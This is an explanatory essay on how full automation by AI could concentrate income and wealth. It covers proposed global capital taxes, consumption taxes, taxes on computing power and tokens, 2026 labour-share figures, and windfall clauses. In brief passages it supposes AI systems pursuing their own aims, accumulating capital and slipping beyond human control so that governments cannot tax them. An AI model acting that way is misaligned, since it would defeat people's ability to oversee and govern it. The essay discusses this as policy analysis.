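If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth earned the same return, US income would become as unequal as US wealth is now. That level of inequality would already be well above the South African record. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, so they would have no income before government support. The 0.75 figure for US wealth inequality is uncertain. Trammell originally used 0.83, from a report by the bank UBS, and lowered it in January 2026 after that report disappeared from the web.

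Trammell and Patel expect income to become more unequal than wealth, because poorer people own the kinds of capital likely to earn less. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. These homes play no part in making robots or running data centres, and much of their value comes from being near jobs. Company shares should do much better, but the richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares.

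The figure of 0.95 is a rough guess, not the result of a model. Incomes would be this unequal if 5% of people shared all the income equally and everyone else got nothing. The figure describes income before taxes and transfers, so living standards could be much less unequal.

### Two families

If everyone saved the same proportion of their income and earned the same return, inequality would settle at this high level. Trammell and Patel expect it to keep growing instead, because rich families tend to save more and earn more on their savings. A family that lives entirely off its capital, earns a return $r$ and reinvests a fraction $s$ of it will have, after $t$ years,

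$$W_t = W_0(1 + sr)^t$$

Suppose two families each start with $100,000 and earn 10% a year. One reinvests half of its return, so its wealth grows at 5% a year, while the other reinvests four-fifths and grows its wealth at 8%. After 50 years the first family has $1.15 million and the second has $4.69 million, about four times as much. If the second family had started with $10 million, 100 times as much as the first, it would end with $469 million, 409 times the first family's wealth.

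The slower family has still become more than eleven times richer. In today's economy it would probably have wages too, and the faster family's investments would help raise them. After full automation, the gap would not narrow by itself. Many families could not manage even 5%, since one with $10,000 would earn $1,000 a year and have to sell its capital to eat. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might need to limit how fast people can spend their capital, so that they and their children don't run out.

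Some investors also earn higher returns than others. American universities with larger endowments tended to earn higher returns between 1980 and 2010, which Piketty attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Much of the economy's growth comes from young private companies, in which most people can't buy shares. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel think the share rose mainly because more of a company's value now lies in technology that outsiders can't easily assess and that the company doesn't want to reveal.

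Trammell seemed less worried about private companies when Patel interviewed him in June 2026. He expected the leading AI companies to sell shares to the public soon, and thought AI could reduce the cost of the disclosures required of listed companies. The concern about private companies is probably the weakest step in the argument, but the conclusion does not depend on it, because both families in the example earn the same return and the gap between them comes entirely from saving.

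Today, new fortunes often overtake old ones because entrepreneurs start companies and heirs waste what they inherit. After full automation, AI systems would do the entrepreneurs' work, and whoever owned the systems would get the profits. Trusts could stop heirs from spending too much. Children would depend almost entirely on their parents' wealth because they could not save from wages. With the medicine in Bostrom's model, parents could live so long that their children would wait centuries to inherit.

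A rapid transition could be very good for even people with small savings. Trammell told Patel that returns would probably be high if machines were productive enough to automate much of the work. At 30% a year, $1,000 would grow to nearly $14,000 in ten years. Someone with no savings would gain nothing this way.

### The end of catch-up growth

Over about the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Poor countries have many workers who lack good equipment, so importing existing machines and methods makes these workers much more productive. Once machines can run without workers, a factory owner has little reason to choose a country for its labour. Trammell and Patel conclude that countries' incomes would then stay roughly proportional to the capital they started with. If one country has $400,000 of capital per person and another has $10,000, and both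 earn and save at the same rates, the first will stay 40 times richer however fast they grow.

They take this point from Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), who warned in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that AI could "arrest or reverse" poor countries' convergence with rich ones. Korinek and Stiglitz go further and say some countries could become poorer in absolute terms. If robots in Ohio could sew shirts more cheaply than workers in Bangladesh, the world price of shirts would fall, and Bangladesh would have to export more of them to pay for the same imports.

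Oil and minerals might not save the countries that export them. In one of Korinek and Stiglitz's models, rich countries combine skilled labour $L$ with imported resources $N$ to produce

$$Y = L^{\gamma}N^{1-\gamma}$$

and the exporters receive a fraction $1-\gamma$ of world output. If new technology cut that fraction from 10% to 5%, world output would have to double before the exporters were as well off as before. Trammell and Patel put the present share of natural resources in world income at about 5%, and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's.

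When machines displace workers in Ohio, the US government can tax the winners in California to compensate them. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no system exists for such payments between countries. Bangladesh's government could tax the winners at home, but most of the gains might be abroad.

This outcome isn't certain. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago who joined Trammell in Patel's interview, pointed out that mobile banking is much more common in Nigeria than in Germany, and thought AI might let poor countries skip stages of development in a similar way. Trammell advised poor countries to train people to use AI and to start buying shares across the world economy now, although the countries that most need such investments have the least money to make them.

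### Why only a global tax would be enough

Trammell and Patel argue that essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality is a global tax on capital, or at least on income from capital, with much higher rates for richer people. They reach this conclusion largely by ruling out the alternatives. Charity would be enough only if rich people became far more generous than they have ever been. Governments could try to steer AI towards tools that assist workers, but as wages rose, companies could earn more by building machines to replace those workers. A tax on land and other natural resources could not raise more than those resources earn, which is now only about 5% of income.

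They qualified their claim in January 2026, after other economists objected. A flat consumption tax whose revenue the government returns to everyone in equal amounts could make spending more equal without discouraging saving, but it would not stop ownership from becoming more concentrated. The word "only" therefore applies to inequality in wealth and pre-tax income, which they care about partly because wealth brings political power.

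The tax would have to be global because capital can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of machinery in two countries, and one country raises its tax. She can't easily ship the machines abroad, but she can make all her new investments in the other country. If capital earns 5% a year, it would take her about eight years to have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the other. At a return of 100% a year, which a fully automated economy might reach, it would take about seven months.

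Factories that need no workers could go almost anywhere, including the open sea or space. A tax haven today stays small because it has few people, so larger countries can easily pressure it. After full automation, a haven might attract so much capital that it outgrows the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel say they have only a tenuous hope of a lasting agreement, based on AI that can monitor governments and help them make binding commitments.

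### Does capital's share have to reach 100%?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income to 70% or 80%, but doubts that labour's share will fall to almost nothing. He argues that this would require machines to be perfect substitutes for workers, or capital to accumulate forever. People save only if they expect a sufficient return, so accumulation stops once an extra machine earns too little to cover its depreciation and compensate savers for waiting.

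The production function above can illustrate his point. Suppose $\sigma = 2$ and capital is now worth three years of output, so that it earns 11% a year before depreciation. As capital accumulates, this return falls towards 3.7%. If machines lose 5% of their value each year and savers require a 3% return after depreciation, capital stops growing when the return before depreciation falls to 8%. By then, the capital stock is about three times its current size and capital's share of income is 46%.

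AI hardware loses value much faster, because better chips soon make it obsolete. Albrecht thinks a loss of 30% a year is plausible, which would raise the required return to 33%. In the same example, the return would stay above 33% forever only if technology made capital and labour together about nine times as productive as they are now. Transformative AI might bring an increase that large. Albrecht's required return is also probably too high, because the progress that makes an old chip obsolete lets a saver buy a better one for the same money.

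The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, replies that Albrecht misses the point by asking how easily capital can replace labour in a world where it has already done so. This is too dismissive, because there could be decades in which machines do most work but human labour still matters, and Albrecht's analysis suits those decades well. Albrecht also argues that a capital tax during that time would reduce investment and so fall largely on workers. Any plan to tax an economy with little paid work has to consider this objection.

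Albrecht's ceiling would still allow a great deal of inequality. If capital's share rose to 70%, labour's would be 30%, about half of what it has usually been. A limit on total capital would not stop its ownership from becoming concentrated either, since patient families could keep buying shares from impatient ones.

### Would people still pay for people?

The technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that human work would lose its value. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he notes that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and 1% did two centuries later, while new kinds of work appeared. He expects people to keep wanting art, company and entertainment from other people even if robots can do everything else better.

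Former farm workers took jobs that machines couldn't do, so the history of farming doesn't settle the matter. The stronger part of Thompson's objection concerns work that people value because a human does it. Imas described an experiment in which participants, using real money, would pay much more for a unique art print by a person than for a unique one by AI. When they learned there would be 500 copies, the price of the human print fell a lot, while the price of the AI print didn't change. People seem to value a connection with an artist, but the experiment suggests that this may support fewer jobs in anything an artist can sell in large numbers.

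Trammell replied by imagining an economist in Mongolia several centuries ago. If she had assumed that machines would make more and more of the goods she knew, she might have predicted that people would soon have enough yurts, yogurt and transport, and would spend nearly all their money on singers. In fact, people invented many other things to buy, and the share of spending on singers stayed negligible. He expects the same to happen again, though he told Patel that either outcome was possible.

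Labour's share of income depends on how much of all spending, including investment, pays for human work. If the owners of capital reinvest half of their income in machines, and half of what everyone consumes is human work, wages make up only a quarter of total income. The owners who want ever more machines are likely to save the most, so their preferences would shape a growing share of spending.

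Thompson also asks why it would matter who owned the robots if everyone had everything they wanted. But people without wages or capital would still need someone to give them money or goods, however low prices fell. Zvi agrees, though he expects a very small tax to be enough. If automation made the economy ten times as large, sharing 5% of output equally would give everyone half of today's average income. He would happily accept a life a thousand times richer than his present one while someone else owned a galaxy. He worries much more that the rich would turn their wealth into political power, which they could use to end the payments.

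### Who would hold the property?

Zvi accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions but finds several of them implausible. Trammell and Patel assume that people will survive, that people rather than AI systems will own most of the capital, and that governments will protect property of any size indefinitely. Thompson also finds it odd to imagine such powerful AI under human control and the property laws of 2025.

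If AI systems could own property, the example of the two families would apply to humanity as a whole. An AI system needs no food or holidays, so it could reinvest almost all its income. People might keep every dollar they had and still end up with a tiny share of the world's capital. If AI systems could not own property, people would still have to rely on them to manage it, and might not understand what the systems were doing.

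Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. But they acknowledge that a ruler with a robot army might not need popular support. They suggest that people no longer needed for production could still have political power if they could cause enough destruction, for example with engineered viruses.

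The threat of violence is a poor foundation for democracy. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that people's useful capacity for violence will shrink along with their economic value, so threats won't give them much leverage. A state that ran mostly on machines would have less reason to fear a virus used as a weapon, because viruses harm people, not machines. It might also treat citizens who could make such weapons as a danger to control.

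Given these objections, the essay's argument holds only if people keep control of AI and the law still protects what they own. The objections apply equally to proposals for giving everyone shares, because a share is worth nothing if no court or government will enforce the owner's rights.

### What the 2026 figures show

In the third quarter of 2026, American employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total of all incomes from production. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reported that this was the first time since 1929 that the share had been below 50%. The yearly figures below come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025), except the 2025 figure, which comes from the 2026 update.

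| Year | Employees' share of US income |
|---|---|
| 1929 | 49.5% |
| 1970 | 58.4% |
| 1980 | 57.7% |
| 2000 | 56.6% |
| 2014 | 52.2% |
| 2019 | 53.3% |
| 2022 | 51.7% |
| 2025 | 50.9% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 49.6% |

About three-quarters of the fall since 1980 had happened by 2022, and ChatGPT came out at the end of that year. The share has fallen faster since then, by about half a percentage point a year, but it also fell by almost three points between 2020 and 2022. AI may have contributed to the recent decline, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

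A narrower measure, labour's share of output in businesses outside farming, was 53.0% in the third quarter, also the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. Hourly pay still rose 1.0% over the year after inflation, but output per hour rose 2.1%.

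Company owners gained only part of the income share that workers lost. Between 1980 and the third quarter of 2025, labour's share of gross domestic income fell by 6.6 points while the share of corporate profits rose by 4.5 points, from 7.2% to 11.7%, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026). ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* points out that national accounts also include the rent that homeowners would receive if they let out their homes. Rental income grew by 92% between early 2015 and early 2026, compared with 68% for wages and salaries. ITIF blames a housing shortage, which has little to do with AI.

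In June, Imas told Patel that there was no sign of mass white-collar unemployment from AI, even in software engineering. Hiring of junior developers was a little below its trend, while demand for senior ones had, if anything, risen. Imas considered graduates' reports of trouble finding computing jobs anecdotal. He also worried that some firms might lay people off to appear to be using AI, so layoffs that companies attribute to AI are also weak evidence of its effect on jobs.

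None of this tests Trammell and Patel's argument yet, because workers are still necessary almost everywhere. Even a factory full of robots depends on people who mined the metals, designed the parts and built the machines. By Trammell's count, capital receives only about 50% of the income across the whole supply chain for American computers and electronics, and that share has been very stable. Labour's share of total income could fall for many other reasons while people remained a bottleneck. A product for which capital's share across the whole supply chain approached 100% would be much better evidence, especially if it were a robot that could build more robots.

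## How to tax an economy with little paid work

Any state scheme for sharing the gains from AI needs revenue, and most of today's revenue comes from work. The US federal government collected $5.2 trillion in fiscal 2025, including $2.7 trillion from individual income taxes and $1.7 trillion from payroll taxes, according to *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) by the Congressional Budget Office. Corporate income taxes brought in less than 9% of the total. Most individual income tax falls on wages and pensions, so *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) estimates that about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from labour.

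Other rich countries are in a similar position. Corporate income taxes supplied 11.9% of the average OECD member's tax revenue in 2023 (OECD, *Revenue Statistics 2025*). Employees' earnings were the main source of personal income tax in all 29 countries that the OECD (2025) examined, although their share had fallen in most since 2011.

The fullest attempt to work out what should replace these taxes is by Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. They first calculate the most that a tax on labour could raise. If workers receive a fraction $1-\alpha$ of all income, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly people cut their hours when they keep less of their pay, the maximum as a share of output is

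$$\frac{R_{\max}}{Y} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, a tax on labour can raise at most 46% of output when workers receive 60% of income, but only 9.5% when they receive 10%. American taxes at all levels of government come to about 25% of output, and no tax on labour could raise that much once workers' share fell below 29%.

The problem concerns shares of output, and output might be much larger by then. If it had grown tenfold, 9.5% of it would be almost four times what American governments collect today. But governments would have to take 95% of wages to collect that much, and the owners of capital would keep nearly all the gains.

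### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, AI does most of the work but people still consume most of what it produces. For this stage, they propose relying mainly on a consumption tax, such as a sales tax or value-added tax, because it doesn't discourage saving.

Suppose someone has $100 and can earn 10% a year on it. With a 25% sales tax, she can buy $80 worth of goods today or $88 worth next year, so waiting still earns her 10%. With a 50% tax on investment income instead, she can buy $100 worth today or $105 worth next year, which halves the reward for waiting. The effect compounds, so over 20 years her $100 would grow to $673 without the tax on investment income and $265 with it.

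When people save less, the economy builds fewer machines, and once machines do all the work, this lowers the growth rate. Suppose owners have machines worth $100 that earn $10 a year, and they reinvest half of the income they keep. A 20% tax on that income takes $2 in the first year. The owners reinvest $4 of the remaining $8, so their capital grows by 4% a year. A consumption tax could take the same $2 out of the $5 they spend. They would still reinvest $5, so their capital would grow by 5% a year.

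Payments to everyone else start equal under the two taxes, but after 50 years they are 61% larger under the consumption tax. Under that tax, the owners can buy only $3 worth of goods in the first year instead of $4, and they take 30 years to catch up.

A consumption tax also taxes existing wealth. Korinek and Lockwood prove that a permanent 25% rate is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% levy on everything people own when the tax starts. An explicit levy on wealth would look like expropriation, and investors would fear another. The consumption tax collects the money gradually, as people spend. Some of it would come from pensioners who had already paid income tax on the wages they saved.

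In an economy with no wages, a consumption tax could make living standards almost equal. If average consumption were $100,000 a year and the government shared the revenue equally, someone who owned nothing could consume $50,000 at a tax rate of 100% and $90,000 at a rate of 900%. No government could collect 900% in practice, because people would buy on the black market or make things at home. Replacing all American taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%. Once a government can't raise the rate further, Korinek and Lockwood accept some tax on ordinary investment income as second best.

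The equal payments do most of the redistribution here. *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, also proposes taxing AI fortunes when their owners spend them, but combines this with cuts to government spending. The tax itself can also be progressive if the government taxes each person's income minus their net saving at rates that rise with the amount.

Their other favoured source of revenue is economic rent, meaning any return above what it takes to get someone to supply something. Land, radio frequencies and satellite orbits earn rent because they exist however heavily a government taxes them. Monopoly profits are also rent, and could be large if a few companies dominate AI.

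Rents are hard to identify, though. Suppose ten companies each invest $1 billion in a new kind of AI, nine fail, and the tenth returns $12 billion. The winner seems to have an enormous surplus, but investors as a group earned only 20%. A heavy tax on winners, with no refund for losers, would stop the next ten companies from investing.

### Harvesting the machines

In the second stage, AI systems both produce and use most of the output, for example by building ever more data centres and power plants. This could happen because the systems pursue aims of their own, or because a few owners already consume as much as they want and reinvest the rest. Taxes on wages and consumer spending would then miss most of the economy, so the government would have to tax capital directly.

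Korinek and Lockwood imagine a single AI entity that owns all the capital. It spends part of each year's output on its own goals. The government takes a fraction $\tau$ of what is left and pays it to people, and the entity reinvests the remainder. If capital $K$ would multiply by $G$ each year without the tax, people's consumption $c$ and next year's capital are

$$c_t = \tau G K_t, \qquad K_{t+1} = (1-\tau)\,G K_t$$

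The government's problem is like deciding how much to cut each year from a growing forest. The best constant rate turns out to be

$$\tau^* = 1-\beta$$

where $\beta$ is the weight that people give to next year's welfare compared with this year's. Economists commonly put it at about 0.96, so the tax should be 4%.

Raising the rate from 4% to 5% shows why patience matters so much. This year's payment would be 25% larger, but capital would grow about 1% more slowly every year, and after about 21 years the payments would be smaller than under the 4% rate. Whether the increase is worthwhile depends on how much the government cares about payments more than two decades away.

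A 4% tax on capital is heavier than it sounds, because it applies to the whole stock and not only to the yearly return. If capital would otherwise grow by 20% a year, the tax takes almost a quarter of that growth. Today's corporate income tax could not serve the same purpose without changes, because companies can deduct depreciation and interest, and a company that reinvested everything might report little profit.

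Faster growth increases the reward for waiting to tax, but it also makes future people richer, so they need the money less. In the simplest version of the model, these effects cancel out exactly, so the best tax rate is the same however productive AI becomes. That result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If it loses value faster than the simplest version assumes, which Korinek and Lockwood think is more realistic, the government should tax more now. In their example, where capital grows by 20% a year before tax, the best rate is about 11%.

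The table applies their formulas to both rates, starting with capital of 100.

| Yearly payment to people | 4% tax | 11% tax |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 4.8 | 13.2 |
| After 10 years | 20 | 25 |
| After 20 years | 81 | 49 |
| After 30 years | 335 | 95 |

The lower tax gives larger yearly payments from year 14, and by year 30 they are more than three times as large as under the higher tax. But people who die early never receive the larger payments. Someone who collects only ten payments gets a total of 181 under the higher tax and 98 under the lower one. She would need to collect 21 payments to be better off under the lower tax.

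Korinek and Lockwood's model contains one representative person who never dies, so it can't include a conflict between people with different risks of death. With a yearly risk of death added to the simple formula, a patient with a 10% chance of dying each year would want a tax of 13.6%, while someone with a 0.5% chance would want 4.5%. Healthy people in charge might keep putting off the benefits, as with Bostrom's launch date. If the government spent some of the early revenue on medicine, more people would live to collect the later payments.

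A prioritarian has a further reason to prefer the higher rate. With the 4% tax, the first recipients are the worst off, and people in year 30 get 70 times as much. In the simple version, weighting all generations equally doesn't help the first recipients, because without discounting the best rate falls to zero and every generation leaves it to the next to collect the tax. The version that gave 11% would still give about 9% without discounting, which is a good reason to trust it more.

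### Robots, computing power and tokens

Korinek and Lockwood judge specific AI taxes by asking whether they fall on something people consume or on something companies use to produce.

| Tax | While people consume most output | Once AI systems absorb most output |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, such as a yearly fee per warehouse robot | Only as a fallback | Useful on robots that AI systems own |
| Computing power, such as a levy on AI chips | Only as a fallback | Useful, because it reaches the AI systems' main asset |
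| Tokens that AI models produce | Good on consumers, with businesses exempt | Misses most output |
| Services from robots or AI, such as robot house cleaning | Good on consumers | Misses most output |

Businesses need an exemption from the token tax because a tax on production is charged again at each stage. If a drug company paid the tax when it used AI to design a medicine and a hospital paid it again when it used AI to plan the treatment, the patient would pay both taxes in the price, and both organisations would have a reason to use less AI. Korinek and Lockwood compare a tax on computing power to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek has an unpaid seat on an economic council that advises Anthropic, which would pay such a tax, though the company had no say in the analysis.

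Three House Democrats introduced a bill in August 2026 that would create the kind of tax Korinek and Lockwood would avoid. It would charge AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Many of these companies' customers are businesses, so much of the tax would fall on production.

The tax would also raise little at these rates. A 3% tax on $100 billion of AI revenue would raise $3 billion. Replacing payroll taxes at that rate would require AI companies to have yearly revenue of $58 trillion, nearly twice the size of the American economy. The bill automatically raises the rates when unemployment goes above 5%, which brings in more money when people need it. However, displaced workers who give up and retire, like many in Levy Yeyati's model, don't count as unemployed, so they wouldn't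 trigger the increase.

Bill Gates has called for taxes on tokens and robots because he thinks the present tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". He has a point. Korinek and Lockwood note that when companies can write off equipment quickly and also deduct interest, the tax on an investment can be negative, which amounts to a subsidy. Governments could end that subsidy without adding a robot tax.

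They also acknowledge an argument for going further. While most people still depend on wages, a robot tax may encourage companies to develop tools that help workers instead of replacing them. This incentive stops working once labour has lost most of its value.

Taxes can do more than raise revenue. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists charges for data centres' water use and emissions, which would make operators pay for costs they impose on their neighbours. Korinek and Lockwood deliberately consider only revenue, so their conclusions aren't evidence against such charges.

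### Work and legitimacy

Matthew Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, thinks the move to consumption taxes would be less dramatic than Korinek and Lockwood suggest. He points out in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025) that most rich countries already have a value-added tax. Even the American income tax works much like a consumption tax for most households, because it exempts many kinds of saving.

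He worries more about people who lose their careers, and doubts that a universal basic income would be enough for them. He would rather use the revenue to subsidise work, including work that means a lot to the person doing it but earns little today. Korinek and Lockwood reply in a footnote that payments should depend on work only if it has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as friendships, a daily routine or political stability. Those benefits may well be real, but a work subsidy gives nothing to someone too ill to work, so it could supplement a basic income, not replace it.

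Weinzierl also defends taxes on capital. Most governments tax dividends and profits even though standard theory implies they shouldn't, and he thinks they do so partly because these taxes make the economic system seem legitimate. If a few owners of AI became vastly richer than everyone else, that legitimacy could matter more than some lost growth. Korinek and Lockwood leave legitimacy out of their equations. But a tax that voters consider unfair may not last long enough to deliver its theoretical benefits.

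His sharpest criticism concerns the second stage. He asks why AI systems beyond human control would let anyone tax them. The harvesting result assumes that governments can still tax whoever owns the capital, so it applies best when a few very rich people own the AI systems and reinvest nearly everything.

### The dispute over a global capital tax

That case is close to the future that Trammell and Patel want to prevent with their global capital tax. They admit the tax would slow growth more than a capital tax does today. Korinek and Lockwood would also tax capital eventually, so part of the disagreement is about when to start.

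Much of the remaining debate is about what the tax is for. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, only consumption counts towards welfare, but a flat consumption tax lets ownership keep concentrating. Suppose one family spends half of its income, including the tax, and another spends a fifth. A 100% consumption tax takes a quarter of the first family's income but only a tenth of the second's, and the second family's fortune grows faster. That family will owe tax when it spends the money, but until then it has the power that comes with ownership.

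Trammell and Patel think keeping this power widely spread is the main reason to have private property at all in an automated economy. If equal consumption were the only goal, the state could own all the capital and share out the proceeds. Some proposals go much further than a 4% harvest. *Billionaire Taxation and Wealth Redistribution* (2025), for example, describes a yearly wealth tax with rates from zero to 90%, which would break up the largest fortunes within a few years.

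The two sides also make different assumptions about saving. Korinek and Lockwood prove that everyone can gain if a government replaces taxes on investment income with a consumption tax, but their proof assumes that everyone is equally patient and can borrow freely. Someone who can't save or borrow gains nothing from untaxed saving and still pays the consumption tax. Trammell and Patel's argument depends on some families being more patient than others.

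Albrecht's objection, that workers would end up paying a capital tax, also depends on saving. In the earlier example, machines replace workers fairly easily, savers insist on a 3% return after depreciation, and capital grows to about three times its present size. With a 50% tax on that return, machines have to earn 6% after depreciation for savers to keep 3%, so capital stays at about its present size. Wages end up 19% lower than without the tax. The lost wages come to about 16% of today's output, while the tax raises only 9%, so workers are worse off even if they receive all the revenue.

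Albrecht adds that a worldwide tax wouldn't solve this, because people can avoid it by saving less. But the example assumes that savers won't accept a return below 3%. Billionaires who already reinvest most of their income, because they have little else to do with it, might save almost as much after the tax, in which case they would bear most of it. Albrecht's case is strongest while wages still matter and ordinary households do much of the saving, and weakens as ownership becomes more concentrated.

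One compromise is to tax large inheritances. Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing inheritances should reduce saving by less than taxing people while they are alive. But an inheritance tax would raise very little if new medicine let the rich live for centuries.

Consumption taxes have a clear advantage when capital can move. Most people don't emigrate easily, so one country can tax its residents' spending without waiting for a global agreement. But Trammell and Patel point out that rich people can postpone their spending until a future government cuts the rate. Korinek and Lockwood avoid this problem by assuming the rate never changes.

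People who live on the payments would be even more exposed to a change of government, because a new majority could cut the payments in a single budget. Partly as insurance, Korinek and Lockwood also favour giving the public a stake in AI companies before the gains arrive, through sovereign wealth funds or universal basic capital.

A country like Bangladesh couldn't use either kind of national tax to collect revenue from gains made abroad, though it could tax the AI services its residents buy from American companies. A global capital tax could in principle pay for transfers to such countries, but Trammell and Patel consider such transfers even more utopian than the tax itself.

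## Promises by AI companies to give away very large profits

A poor country can't tax the profits of a company abroad, but the company could promise in advance to share them with the country's people. Bostrom suggested this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He proposed that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, which he called the common good principle. A company could act on this principle by adopting a "windfall clause", under which its shareholders would keep all profits up to some very high ceiling, such as $1 trillion a year, and everyone in the world would get an equal share of the rest.

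Bostrom thought the promise would cost companies almost nothing, because any one of them was extremely unlikely to earn so much. They could start with a voluntary commitment, and governments could later turn it into law. A commenter in *Superintelligence 28*, part of an online reading group on the book, replied that everyone would support the principle beforehand, but that anyone who gained an advantage was unlikely to share it.

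### Promising before anyone expects to pay

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a University of Oxford report that OpenAI helped to fund, gives the fullest version of the idea. A company would sign a binding contract with a separate body that distributes the money. The company would owe large payments only in years when it earned a windfall, meaning a profit of at least about 1% of gross world product, the total yearly output of the world economy. Unlike a fixed dollar sum, this threshold would not become easier to reach as the world economy grew.

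The promise is cheapest when a windfall seems remote. O’Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. It would then owe $488 billion a year. After discounting future payments by 10% a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million, about 60% more than the most generous American corporate donor gave in 2015. (They multiply by 0.9 for each year of waiting. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion.)

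The same promise would cost far more for a company that today expects transformative AI soon. If the company has a 10% chance of owing the same $488 billion a year, starting in five years, its expected cost is about $330 billion. In 2019, a company could have made the promise at an expected cost of a few tenths of a percent of that amount.

Low expected cost also matters legally, because American directors have to act in their company's interest. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, judge a decision by what directors could reasonably expect when they made it. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, gave Mark Zuckerberg share options that later brought him over $5.3 billion. The pay looks absurd in hindsight but was probably reasonable at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts would treat a windfall clause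 the same way. A board that expected to give away $330 billion would find this argument harder to use.

A company that signed a clause promising to give away very large profits might find it easier to recruit researchers and face less pressure for heavy taxes or nationalisation. It would get these benefits immediately, decades before it might have to pay. These benefits don't seem to have been enough, since no leading AI company is known to have signed such a clause.

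### What a company would owe

The clause would work like an income tax with brackets. These are the illustrative rates that O’Keefe and colleagues suggest:

| Part of the company's yearly profit, as a share of gross world product | Share of that part it gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year, roughly its present size, and a company makes an annual profit equal to 2% of that, or $2.4 trillion. The company owes nothing on the first $120 billion, 1% of the next $1,080 billion and 20% of the remaining $1,200 billion. That comes to $10.8 billion plus $240 billion, or about $251 billion, which is 0.209% of world output and about 10% of the company's profit. Shared equally among 8.2 billion people, it would give each person about $31 a year.

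| Profit as a share of gross world product | Profit | Amount owed | Share of profit | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.2 trillion | $11 billion | 0.9% | $1.30 |
| 2% | $2.4 trillion | $251 billion | 10% | $31 |
| 5% | $6 trillion | $971 billion | 16% | $118 |
| 10% | $12 trillion | $2.2 trillion | 18% | $265 |

Under the $1 trillion ceiling in Bostrom's original version, the company earning $2.4 trillion would give away $1.4 trillion, or about $170 per person. The later version's lower rates leave the company more money to invest and less reason to hide its profits, but the resulting $31 per person a year could not replace anyone's wages.

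The brackets would also raise much less money if several companies shared the windfall. If ten companies each earned 1% of gross world product, they would together owe $108 billion. A single company with the same total profit would owe twenty times as much. Competition would probably lower prices, which helps customers, but very little would be left for people who can't afford AI services however low the price. A company could not get around the brackets by splitting itself into subsidiaries, because the contract would add their profits together.

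AI companies are far from making profits this large. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had earned 1% of gross world product. In 2018 Apple earned about 0.06%, and only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned more than 0.1%. OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web. Even if all its revenue were profit, that revenue would have to grow about thirtyfold to reach the 1% threshold. But its revenue had almost tripled in a year, and at that rate it would grow thirtyfold in just over three years.

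### Who would receive the money

O'Keefe and colleagues outline three ways to distribute the money without choosing among them. A fund run by experts in fields such as public health and economics could pay for whatever projects do the most good per dollar. A trust could treat everyone alive as an equal beneficiary. Or a group of specialist teams could use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals, with a board that includes governments, AI companies and elected representatives.

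The choice would make a large difference to the poor. If the $251 billion went only to the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, each would get about $310 a year, or more than three months' income at $3 a day. A health programme might help them even more, since the charity evaluator GiveWell, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite, found malaria prevention more cost-effective than giving cash. But equal payments are simple, and people who expect to receive one have a reason to defend the arrangement.

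An international fund would help people whom national taxes usually don't. The United States could collect much more than $251 billion from the same company, but it would probably spend nearly all of it on Americans. O'Keefe and colleagues would accept a well-designed global tax in place of the clause, but not a poorly designed national one. Like Trammell and Patel, they consider such a global tax politically unrealistic for now.

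### Could the promise make AI safer?

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied whether companies racing to build transformative AI would be less reckless if the prize were shared. In their model, which extends earlier work by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each company has a capability, meaning how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the company with the highest score wins.

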